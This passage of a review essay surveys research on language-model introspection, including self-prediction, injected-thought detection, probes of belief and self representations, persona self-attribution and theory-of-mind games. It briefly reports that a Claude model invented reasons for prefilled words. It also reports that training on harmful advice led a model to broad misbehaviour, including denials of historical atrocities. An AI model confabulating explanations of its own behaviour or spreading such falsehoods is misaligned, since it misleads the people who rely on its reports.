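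In the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning. The researchers take this as proof that models have access to their long-term behaviour. But their own analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. When it predicted its choice, one late layer spread its attention more widely over the text, which the researchers conjecture leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. Asking for a prediction may therefore make a model think harder about the dilemma, and so give an answer that matches its later choice without any knowledge of itself.

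A model's explanations can also carry information about that model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for predicting the first model's behaviour. This held for every family tested, including Gemma 3, whose models wrote no reasoning that an explanation could draw on.

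Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe their internal workings. One task was to describe what kind of text activates a given feature. Another was to predict what patching would do to an answer, for instance whether copying activations from a sentence about Rome would turn "France" into "Italy". A third was to say how the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B".

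After training, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the effect of patching on its own answers 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a version of Llama trained to predict Qwen. For the hints, the figures were 83% for Qwen and 58% for Llama. Without this training, Qwen's figures were 5% for patching and 9% for the hints, so its ability to give these reports came almost entirely from training.

### Being similar to oneself

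A model can predict its own behavior better than other models do just because they differ from it. Suppose Llama answers questions about its own habits by describing the habits of models trained on similar text. That description will fit Llama better than it fits Qwen, even though Llama hasn't consulted its internal states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, think this may explain Binder and colleagues' results, and they designed a test that controls for how similar the models are.

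They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differ in grammaticality. One measure of a model's preference comes directly from the probabilities it assigns:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the other measure, the researchers asked the model a question, such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. For every pair of models A and B, they calculated the correlation between A's answers and B's direct preferences. If A has privileged access, its answers should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of a near-twin, such as a model trained the same way from different random starting values.

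A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where knowing the right answer couldn't make the answers and probabilities agree. However, the correlations in the grammar experiment never exceeded 0.25, even within a model. The answers carried little information about any model's probabilities, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

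Resemblance also matters for Li and colleagues' results. They trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers converted the activations to fit it. But Llama-3-8B, the earlier version of the model, scored 77, which suggests that close relatives can share a model's advantage in describing its own features.

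In this task, every model also received the feature's direction as an input. The other models had the same evidence but were worse at reading it, so their lower scores don't show privileged access. The hint task is a better test because the models saw only text. Qwen may have done better because it could work out how it would answer the question, while Llama had to guess.

### Reporting a planted thought

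Reports about a model's current internal state need another control, because the prompt may reveal that state. Li Ji-An and colleagues derived labels from a model's activations and found that the model could learn from examples to predict the labels for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted the labels at least as well using only the words' representations before the model had processed them. When the labels had no connection to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

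Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving a Claude model an internal state that it couldn't infer from the prompt. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. While the model answered, Lindsey added a vector representing a concept such as "bread" to its activations.

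When the injection used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected it and named the concept on about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. On the successful trials, it reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

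In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had added the concept of bread to Claude's activations before the word appeared, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the concept after the word had no such effect. The invented reasons resemble the split-brain patient's story about getting a Coke, except that Claude's answer depended on an earlier internal state.

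The two experiments worked best at different layers, and Lindsey concludes that models have several mechanisms for such reports rather than one general ability. Lindsey also requires a model to represent a state as its own before reporting it, but acknowledges that the experiments don't show this directly.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection on up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept on at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept.

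Lederman and Mahowald also found that when they stopped steering before the model began its answer, it detected injections about as often but named the right concept much less often, particularly when they had steered its later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response, and right ones usually came later. They therefore think the model notices that something is unusual and then guesses what it is, while continued steering makes the injected concept more likely to come up. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often make up explanations afterwards.

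As a control, they injected a concept into Qwen and asked whether *another* model had received one. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often about the other model as about itself. At other layers it said "yes" more often about itself, but even there its reports weren't very discriminating. In one such setting, it claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so some of the effect remains after these controls.

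Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a concept injected into their activations from an unusual prompt. In some trials they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart. This suggests that they respond to anything unusual. It doesn't rule out self-monitoring, because, as Singh and colleagues note, a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them.

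Asking a model where its activations were changed, rather than whether they were, avoids a bias towards "yes". Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from throughout its training, eventually answered correctly 90% of the time, against 11% for guessing. But a probe could identify the sentence 98% of the time very early in training, when the model's answers were still at chance. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37% of the time. The change is evidently easy to detect, so a model that learns to report it may have no access to subtler states.

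OLMo succeeded before the training that turns a model into an assistant. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models detect planted thoughts best when they speak as the assistant, and attributes the ability largely to that training. The tasks differ, so both findings could be right. A model may carry a readable trace of the change before that training, and learn only during it to use the trace as a reason to say that something has happened to it.

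### Why the answer depends on what is reported

A model can report only what leaves some trace in its activations or in the text it can see. Sampling temperature, for example, is a setting that controls how randomly the next word is chosen from the model's probabilities. It takes effect after the model has computed those probabilities, so the activations at that point contain no sign of it. As expected, a study cited by Barez and colleagues found that models were no better at predicting their own temperature than other models' temperatures.

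Blandfort and Pawar give a similar explanation for their results. When a model processes a prompt, it computes something about its response to that prompt, and training can teach it to report this. But how often it would give way across a hundred law questions depends on what its weights would produce in many separate conversations, and nothing in that computation represents this rate. People may be better able to report such rates because they can remember some of their past behavior, while a model normally starts each conversation without a record of the others.

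Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour the records covered, but the gains didn't carry over broadly. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies. The fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so their new self-descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before it.

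Planted thoughts are the easiest case for self-report, because researchers put a strong signal into the model's activations and ask about it immediately. A model's knowledge is an intermediate case. Results on correctness prediction suggest that trying to recall a fact can leave a trace, but the trace is weak and other models' activations contain much of the same information.

Song and colleagues' next-word experiment doesn't fit this pattern so well. A model computes probabilities for the next word when it reads the start of a sentence, so the information should be available, but the models' answers showed no sign of privileged access. Training may explain the difference. Song and colleagues' models weren't trained to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' models were also poor at it before such training. Naphade and colleagues found an advantage without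 this training, but they didn't control for how closely each model resembled the others.

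## Whether probes find one representation for self and others

A model might represent its own beliefs the same way it represents a character's, whether or not it can report its own accurately. Researchers can look for a shared representation by training a probe on each and comparing the two probes. They first have to decide what counts as the model's own belief, and much of the evidence depends on that choice.

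### A barista and an all-seeing reader

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true from the character's point of view and another to predict whether it was true for an "oracle", a reader who sees everything and stands for the model itself.

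Probes on many attention heads outside the first layers could predict the oracle's verdict, and the best was right 97.8% of the time. Probes on most heads predicted the character's verdict no better than chance, and the best averaged 78.3% accuracy. The ten best heads for the character were all in layer 10, while the ten best for the oracle were in layers 13 to 15.

The character's verdict is harder to read because it combines two facts. Let s be 1 if the statement matches the end of the story and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be 1 if Noor witnessed the swap and 0 if she didn't. Then

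oracle's verdict = s

Noor's verdict = 1 if s = w, and 0 otherwise

If a head held s and w in separate directions without combining them, a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues tested the ten best heads, and all ten exceeded this baseline, but the largest margin was little more than three percentage points. These heads seem to represent Noor's point of view, but only weakly.

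Before steering, Mistral chose the correct one of two descriptions of a character's belief for 95% of true beliefs but only 33% of false ones. Steering along the direction of the character's probe changed almost nothing. Steering along a direction for statements that are true for the character and false for the oracle raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. The share of stories in which Mistral got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose from 31% to 58%. Random directions had little effect.

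In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories where the model answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. The steering seems mostly to have pushed this model towards whichever answer contradicted the facts of the story.

### What the oracle knows

Zhu and colleagues describe the oracle probe as reading the model's own belief, but they trained it only on whether a statement matches the story. The same data would train a probe for whether a sentence agrees with the passage above it. In Frith and Happé's sweet-tube example, the oracle probe would read something like "there is a pencil in the tube", which describes the world rather than anyone's belief about it.

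The stories also state all the relevant facts, so the model is never ignorant of anything the probe tests. If a story didn't mention which milk the coworker used, the pitcher would still contain a particular milk, but the reader wouldn't know which. Researchers could then probe for the model's own ignorance.

Later studies mostly refined the findings about characters. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) probed models of different sizes, with different training and prompts, and added controls for spurious correlations in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. They found that larger and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs better, but that changes to the prompt easily disrupt these representations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the oracle's view is much more stable. It treats this view as the model's own belief and concludes that models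 represent a distinction between self and other. But the oracle's view could also be more stable because it is just the content of the text, while the character's view has to be inferred from it.

The number of attention heads that track a character's perspective may depend on what the model is shown. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed models videos of two agents moving between rooms, with closed doors blocking their view. Many heads, from the middle layers to the last, tracked the main character's perspective. The researchers think the agents' beliefs are easy for a model to carry forward because this world is simple.

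### One store for beliefs and facts

Two probes can succeed without showing how the model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They asked a model either what Anna thinks or what is true. They then searched for a small set of directions that controlled the answer, so that copying activations along these directions from one prompt into another would carry over the first prompt's colour.

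In three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of their full effect. The models seem to use the same kind of representation for the colour Anna believes and the true colour, and the content of that representation doesn't determine which is which.

Another set of directions, which Steele and colleagues call a router, selects between the two at the end of the question. They took activations from a prompt about a different object in a different colour and copied them into the question. The model never answered with that colour, as it would have if the activations had carried it. Activations from a prompt about belief made it name the colour Anna believed the object was, and activations from a prompt about reality made it name the true colour. The routers for belief and reality were largely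 separate, and removing the belief router from one model reduced its accuracy about Anna's belief from 96% to zero. Similarly, divergence heads seem to select the outdated or current version, while other heads retrieve the answer.

A probe alone would have been misleading. In one model, a probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the directions that controlled the answer didn't use that information.

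These results come from short, formulaic prompts and don't test the model's own beliefs. The phrase "in reality" doesn't present the red cup as anyone's belief, and neither does the oracle's verdict. One could add a sentence about what "you" believed before reading the passage and check whether Anna's router selects that too. It might not, since in one model a question about what Anna thinks Ben thinks used the same slot but a separate router.

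### Alice, Bob and "me"

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, did include the speakers. They studied how models, mainly Qwen3-32B, keep track of several people in the same text. When the model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", it represents the current person as tall at the words about Alice. At the words about Bob, it represents the current person as cool and the previous person as tall. It therefore has a current-entity slot and a prior-entity slot, which use different directions for the same trait. The weights that read "tall" from one slot are almost unrelated to those that read it from the other (a correlation of 0.11).

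To find these slots, the researchers wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Four sentences hinted at one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition, without naming it. The researchers trained a probe with several sets of weights, and the probe learned which set to use for which character at each point in the text. It decoded the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well, but did worse on most earlier ones.

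The model uses the two slots for different purposes. When it was asked who came after Alice, changing the information about her stored at Bob's words changed its answer. When it was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, it used the information stored at Alice's own words. A probe could also read Alice's height at Bob's words, but changing that copy had almost no effect on the answer.

In another version, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and each described itself once. For example, the assistant's turn might begin "Me: I wake at dawn without alarms". The same slots held the speakers' traits at the same positions, and the probe read them about as accurately as it read the traits of invented characters. Bogdan and Lindsey found no special treatment of self-descriptions in two larger models either. They also found no slot reserved for the user or the assistant.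 One slot held characters the current speaker had mentioned earlier, so its contents depended on whose turn it was.

This is good evidence that a model stores stated facts about "me" in the same format as stated facts about Alice. It is little evidence about self-knowledge, because the researchers assigned the traits at random and used descriptions written by another model. The tested model could learn whether the assistant "wakes at dawn" only from the text. The probe's training data also included self-descriptions. A stricter test would train the probe only on third parties and then apply it to "me".

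*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) comes closer to that test, using sentences about pain. In three models, a direction derived from third-person sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.73 with one derived from matching first-person sentences, and each direction worked well on the other kind of sentence. But first-person sentences moved the activations about twice as far along the first-person direction as third-person sentences did, and the change of pronoun alone explained only a small part of the difference. Most of the representation is therefore shared, with something extra for the first person. But an "I" in a prompt may not refer to the model, and results about pain may not apply to knowledge.

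### Marking a message as one's own

If a model stores facts about itself and others in the same format, it still needs a way to tell whose they are. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for a mark of this kind, which they call a self-index. They placed the same text in a conversation as a message from the assistant, from the user or from the system (the developer's instructions), then compared the resulting activations. If D is the distance between the activations for two roles, then

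R(assistant) = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each of them. R for the assistant is then 0.25, which means its version is much farther from the other two than they are from each other. The researchers counted a layer as carrying the mark if R was lower for the assistant than for the other two roles in at least 80% of texts.

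Of 25 open models, 13 had such a mark. Seven of these could also identify their own messages, and no model could do so without the mark. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, assigned "you" a probability of 0.77 when asked who had written an assistant message, and at most 0.07 when the same text appeared in another role.

The researchers then edited eight directions per layer to give an assistant message the values it would have had as a user message. In all six models they edited, the rate of claiming the message fell to 7% or less. Giving a user message the assistant's values made the models claim it more often, but the size of the increase varied widely.

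The mark also affected behavior in a game that didn't involve asking who wrote a message. In the game, a message said that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message was the assistant's and guess the number if it was the user's. Where the models could play the game properly, editing the mark changed which role they took, and only in the expected direction.

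This doesn't contradict Bogdan and Lindsey, because a model could store "patient" the same way for everyone and separately mark which side of the conversation a message came from. The single mechanism in Frith and Happé's account would also have to record whether the agent is "I" or somebody else.

But the mark identifies a role in a conversation. It can appear on text the model didn't write, and it doesn't indicate what the model knows. The mark also depends partly on formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. When Li and colleagues removed the block and had the model answer without reasoning, the mark remained in only 9 of 64 layers, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The mark was much more robust when the model reasoned first. Twelve of the 25 models had no such mark, so a model evidently doesn't need one to be a capable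 assistant.

### The Assistant and the characters it plays

A model can also speak as a pirate or a librarian, and then "I" refers to that character instead of the usual assistant. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters. The model then judged whether it had written each summary, answering as each character and as the plain Assistant. As the Assistant, it claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's. The characters' claims to each other's summaries were asymmetric. The pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's.

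To explain this, G. measured entropy, meaning how spread out the model's predictions for the next word are as it reads. For characters very unlike the Assistant, the best predictor of whether they would claim a text was

advantage = entropy when reading as the Assistant − entropy when reading as the character

The pirate therefore tends to claim a text that is easier to predict as a pirate than as the Assistant. Comparing the pirate with the dragon, who wrote the text, didn't predict the pirate's claims. When G. replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the other characters, the Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but one of the worst for characters similar to it.

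G. suggests that the model represents each character as a departure from the Assistant, so the Assistant is always available for comparison. If so, the model uses its default self to represent others, which resembles Goldman's view that people understand others by starting from themselves. The evidence for this mechanism is only correlational, though, and recognising a writing style is very different from judging what somebody knows.

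The personas a model plays also share some machinery. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how much a model would like various tasks while playing one persona, then applied them to other personas. For every pair, the probes predicted preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would explain. This suggests that the model uses a common representation of preference for whichever persona it is playing.

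Beliefs appear to work differently. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model playing Darwin comes to represent his errors as true, such as the claim that light travels through an aether. They trained a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also challenged the model's false claims and checked whether it relied on them in later reasoning. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

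| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice, leading to broad misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first kind of training made the model speak convincingly as the character but hardly changed what it represented as true. Prompting it to play the character also changed this little. So the model doesn't adopt Darwin's beliefs just by speaking as him, and it seems to treat them much as it treats Noor's belief about the milk. Deeper training weakens this separation between the character's beliefs and the model's own. The figures for harmful advice are not directly comparable, because they come from different false statements, such as denials of historical atrocities.

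Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. Their figures give some reason to worry about this. The period's false beliefs scored 0.43 after the first kind of training, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above typical false statements. Like the oracle probe, a truth probe tests what the model represents about the world, so a high score for "the Earth orbits the Sun" shows that the model treats this as true, but not that it represents itself as knowing it.

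### Storing facts, tracking beliefs and monitoring knowledge

These studies show most clearly that models store stated facts about themselves and others in a shared format. This doesn't favour any one account of self-knowledge, since even a dedicated self-monitoring mechanism could store its results in that format.

The evidence on belief tracking shows that models keep a character's beliefs and the facts of a story in the same store, and that a separate step selects between them. Supporters of self-other parity would expect the model's own beliefs, represented as beliefs, to go through the same step as a character's. The experiments don't test this, because they treat the facts of the story as the model's own view.

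None of the probes compares a character's ignorance with the model's own inability to recall something. Such a comparison could use the model's internal signals of confidence and of unfamiliar names, but there may be no single representation of the self. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) probed four models for several concepts related to self-consciousness and found that different concepts involved different patterns of attention heads.

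A suitable experiment could use the design of the Noor stories. Researchers would choose some films whose directors the model can recall and some whose directors it can't. For each film, they would write one story stating that Sally knows who directed it and another stating that she doesn't, without naming the director in either. Sally's knowledge and the model's would then vary independently. The researchers could train a probe on Sally's knowledge and test it on the model's own, using questions about the films that don't mention Sally. To rule out a probe that merely detects obscure films, they could use films whose directors only one of two models can recall, and check whether the probe's output changes with the model.

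## Whether modelling others and modelling oneself succeed and fail together

If a model uses one mechanism to track its own knowledge and other people's, it should do about equally well at both, as long as the two tasks are otherwise alike. Researchers can check this from behaviour alone, as psychologists do when they ask whether autistic people find both abilities difficult. Ackerman ran the most direct test of this on 28 language models released since May 2024, using the text game in which "you" and other characters watch objects go into a bag, a box and a basket.

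### Two turns of the game

The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are their opponents. Players outside the room can't see what happens inside, but they know who enters and leaves.

In one self-knowledge turn, all four players are in the room when C puts an apple in the box. Then A leaves, and some time passes. A will have to say what is in the box. B, C and D are still inside, and any of them could have moved the apple, so A should give up half a point to ask B. If A had stayed in the room, the right choice would be to pass.

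In the teammate's version, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag while A watches. When asked what is in the bag, B will wrongly say "apple", so A should give up half a point to tell B about the ball. If B stays, A should pass.

Ackerman wrote 26 scenarios with different combinations of who knows what. Each model played each scenario ten times, with varying objects and containers, and ten people played each scenario once. A player who always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50% in every condition.

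The human participants did well on all the tasks. When models had to act without written reasoning, the most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at judging what it knew itself. Models that did well on one task about others generally did well on the rest of those tasks. Self-knowledge scores did not correlate with scores on any other task, and they were no higher in newer or more capable models. Written reasoning removed most of the gap, making the best models almost perfect on every task and bringing some level with people on self-knowledge.

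Ackerman also ran two control experiments on models that had shown some success at judging others. In one, the model read a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story. In the other, it read the same story but answered a direct question, such as whether it knew for certain what the box contained, instead of choosing an action. The table gives average scores for seven models (six for the direct questions) answering without written reasoning.

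| What the model has to judge | Standard game | Knowledge listed | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | not asked |

The two kinds of turn in the standard game differ in more than whose knowledge is in question. Those other differences could explain why models appear to judge others' knowledge with machinery that they don't apply to their own.

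### Other explanations for the gap

The turns call for different actions, so response habits could produce part of the gap. Ackerman found that models without written reasoning tend to tell whoever has to answer, even when telling is pointless. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, paid to tell B about an orange that B had seen go into the bag. When the model itself must answer, there is nobody useful to tell, and many models seem to pass. Five of the seven models in the table scored exactly 50% on self-knowledge, the score a player would get by always passing.

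The direct questions avoid this problem because the model answers "yes" or "no" about both itself and its teammate. The gap shrank only from 36 points to 34, so a habit of telling or passing can't be the main cause. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, was right about its teammate every time but about itself only half the time.

The payoffs also differ. If A asks B, the team gains a point for the right answer and loses half a point for asking. If A passes, the team gains a point only if the apple is still in the box. Let q be the chance that it is. Then asking is the better choice when

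1 − 0.5 > q, or equivalently q < 0.5.

A player who thinks the apple probably hasn't moved should therefore pass, even if they know they can't be sure. Telling a mistaken teammate is clearly better than passing, because it earns half a point where passing would certainly earn zero. In one reasoning trace Ackerman published, DeepSeek-R1 worked through this calculation, concluded that the object had probably not moved, and passed. Ackerman scored this as a failure of self-knowledge, though the model had noted that it couldn't be certain. The direct question avoids this problem too, since it is about certainty and involves no points.

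A third difference affects both versions. When the teammate is ignorant, the story describes the switch that the teammate missed. When A is ignorant, the story describes no switch, so the model has to consider that the text may leave out an event. In most stories, an object stays where it was unless the text says it moved. DeepSeek-R1 relied on this assumption in another failed turn, concluding that the brick must still be in the basket because the scenario described no change.

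Listing what each player knew brought six of the seven models to 100% on self-knowledge. But the list included a reminder that things can happen while the player is out of the room, which gave them the point they had been missing. Ackerman concludes that models have trouble seeing themselves as a player subject to the same rules as everyone else. They might instead have trouble accounting for events that a story doesn't describe, regardless of who misses them. Researchers could test this with a story in which a character called Carla leaves while others stay inside and no further changes are described, then ask the model whether Carla knows for certain what is in the box. If the answer were yes, the mistake would have nothing to do with how models see themselves.

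High scores on the teammate's knowledge may also exaggerate how well models track other minds. In those scenarios, a teammate who knows the truth is always in the room at the end, and one who doesn't is always outside. A model could score 100% by telling the teammate whenever they are outside. The same rule would score only 50% at distinguishing true beliefs from false ones, because in that task the teammate always ends up outside. Six of the seven models scored between 53% and 63% on that task, while GPT-5.2 scored 98%. But when Ackerman asked directly what a mistaken teammate believed, models were right 99.7% of the time, so they could work out the belief even if they didn't act on it.

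An equally simple rule, asking whenever "you" are outside, would have given the models a perfect score on self-knowledge. They didn't use it, so they treat "you" and the teammate differently. The cause could be separate machinery, or shared machinery that the story prompts them to use only for the teammate.

The lack of correlation between self-knowledge and the other tasks is weak evidence for separate machinery. If nearly every model scores about 50% on self-knowledge, there is little variation for another score to correlate with. Some of the weakest models did score further from 50%, but mostly below chance, and one scored 15%. Scores that low are more likely to reflect a misreading of the game than a degree of self-knowledge.

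In Ackerman's experiments with longer stories, extra changes in who knew what made models that reasoned in writing less accurate in judging what others knew, but didn't affect their judgements about their own knowledge. The models might use different procedures for the two, but the tasks also differ. To judge its own knowledge, a model mostly needs to notice where it was at the end, whereas judging whether a teammate's belief is still true can require following every move.

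### Confidence in stored knowledge

This game tests judgements about knowledge of a scene, so even a clear failure would not show that models misjudge stored knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) had already tested judgements about stored knowledge with the Delegate Game.

In this game, a model and a teammate together try to get as many questions right as possible. The model first sees a record of earlier questions, including how often the teammate was right. It then answers each new question or hands it to the teammate. A good player hands over questions it is unsure of, and more of them if the teammate is strong. The game therefore requires the model to judge both its own knowledge and its teammate's in the same decision.

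Ackerman had already asked each model the same questions outside the game, so he could check whether models kept the questions they had got right. A model might do this just by keeping questions that look easy. To allow for that, he used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things go together after removing what a third explains. With one control, the formula is

r(k, c | e) = [r(k, c) − r(k, e) × r(c, e)] / √([1 − r(k, e)²] × [1 − r(c, e)²])

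Here k is whether the model keeps the question, c is whether it got the question right before, and e is how easy the question looks. If k and c correlate at 0.4, and each correlates with e at 0.5, the partial correlation between k and c, controlling for e, is only 0.2. Ackerman controlled for several signs of difficulty at once, including the topic and length of the question. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

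Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation was often above zero but never higher than 0.3. It is low partly because a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman replaced past correctness with how widely the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, the correlation rose to nearly 0.5 in the best model. Models apparently use some internal sign of confidence, but the signs of difficulty he controlled for often predicted their decisions at least as well. Some of those signs were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

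Nearly all the models also handed more questions to stronger teammates. This sensitivity was unrelated to a model's size or performance, whereas newer models made more use of their own confidence. The difference is some evidence that the two abilities develop separately. However, a model needed only its teammate's overall success rate, which it could get from the record. Judging which questions a particular teammate could answer would be closer to judging which ones the model could answer itself.

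A model's general willingness to answer also affects its score. OpenAI's models almost always kept more questions than they should have. A poor estimate of the teammate probably did not cause this, because *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, describes much the same pattern of over- and underconfidence when models had no teammate and could pass instead.

The interim report also found that Claude Sonnet 4's decisions reflected its past correctness on all four sets of questions. In the game with the bag and the box, the same model scored 50% on self-knowledge, both when it acted and when it answered directly. That failure can't come from a general inability to use information about itself. But the Delegate Game doesn't show privileged access, because Ackerman didn't test whether another model's confidence would have predicted these decisions equally well.

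Results on different tests of self-knowledge don't necessarily match either. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model gets a question it has answered before, without seeing its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. A model that can tell what it would have said should now give a different answer. The models that did best at this were not generally those that did best in the Delegate Game, and even they changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. Since results can differ even between two tests of self-knowledge, a gap between results on a test of self-knowledge and a test of mindreading may only show that the tests require different skills.

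### When "I" means the user

The KaBLE benchmark seems at first to offer another comparison between self and others. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) used it to test whether models recognise that somebody holds a false belief. On average, models were right 54.4% of the time for first-person beliefs ("I believe that...") and 80.7% for beliefs held by a third person, such as Mary.

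The "I" in these prompts is the user, though, not the model. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The model explains that this is a myth instead of answering 10%. KaBLE therefore compares how a model handles the user's beliefs and a third person's, not its own.

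The published version of the study covers 24 models and reports how much less often they acknowledged false beliefs than true ones. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the drop for older models was 38.6% for beliefs the user stated in the first person and 15.5% for beliefs attributed to a third person. For models released from GPT-4o onwards, the first-person drop was still 34.3%, but the third-person drop was only 1.6%.

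Suzgun and colleagues suggest that models tend to correct the user's error or avoid attributing a false belief to the user. A model that can report Mary's false belief presumably has the machinery to report the user's, so a conversational habit is a likelier cause than separate machinery. It is therefore risky to infer separate machinery from any gap in performance between statements about "I" or "you" and statements about a third person.

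### Whether models project their own knowledge onto others

Goldman thinks people understand others by starting from their own minds. If language models do the same, their own knowledge should sometimes distort their judgements about people who lack it. People make this mistake, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, a girl puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Adults estimated how likely the girl was to look in each container first. Those who knew the violin was in the red container rated that container 11 percentage points higher than those who knew only that the violin had moved.

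Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated the experiment with three OpenAI models (in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues). GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% whether or not it had been told where the violin was. GPT-4o gave about 77% when it had been told and 43% when it hadn't, the opposite of the human bias. GPT-4o-mini gave only 12% to 35%, apparently because it estimated where the violin might be instead of where the girl would look.

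None of the three models made the human mistake, which counts against the idea that models start from their own knowledge, at least in this task. But the task resembles many published false-belief tests, and GPT-5 may have recognised it. When Yongsatianchot had GPT-5 predict how people would answer, about half of its reasoning traces mentioned research findings. It also predicted that people would do better than they did.

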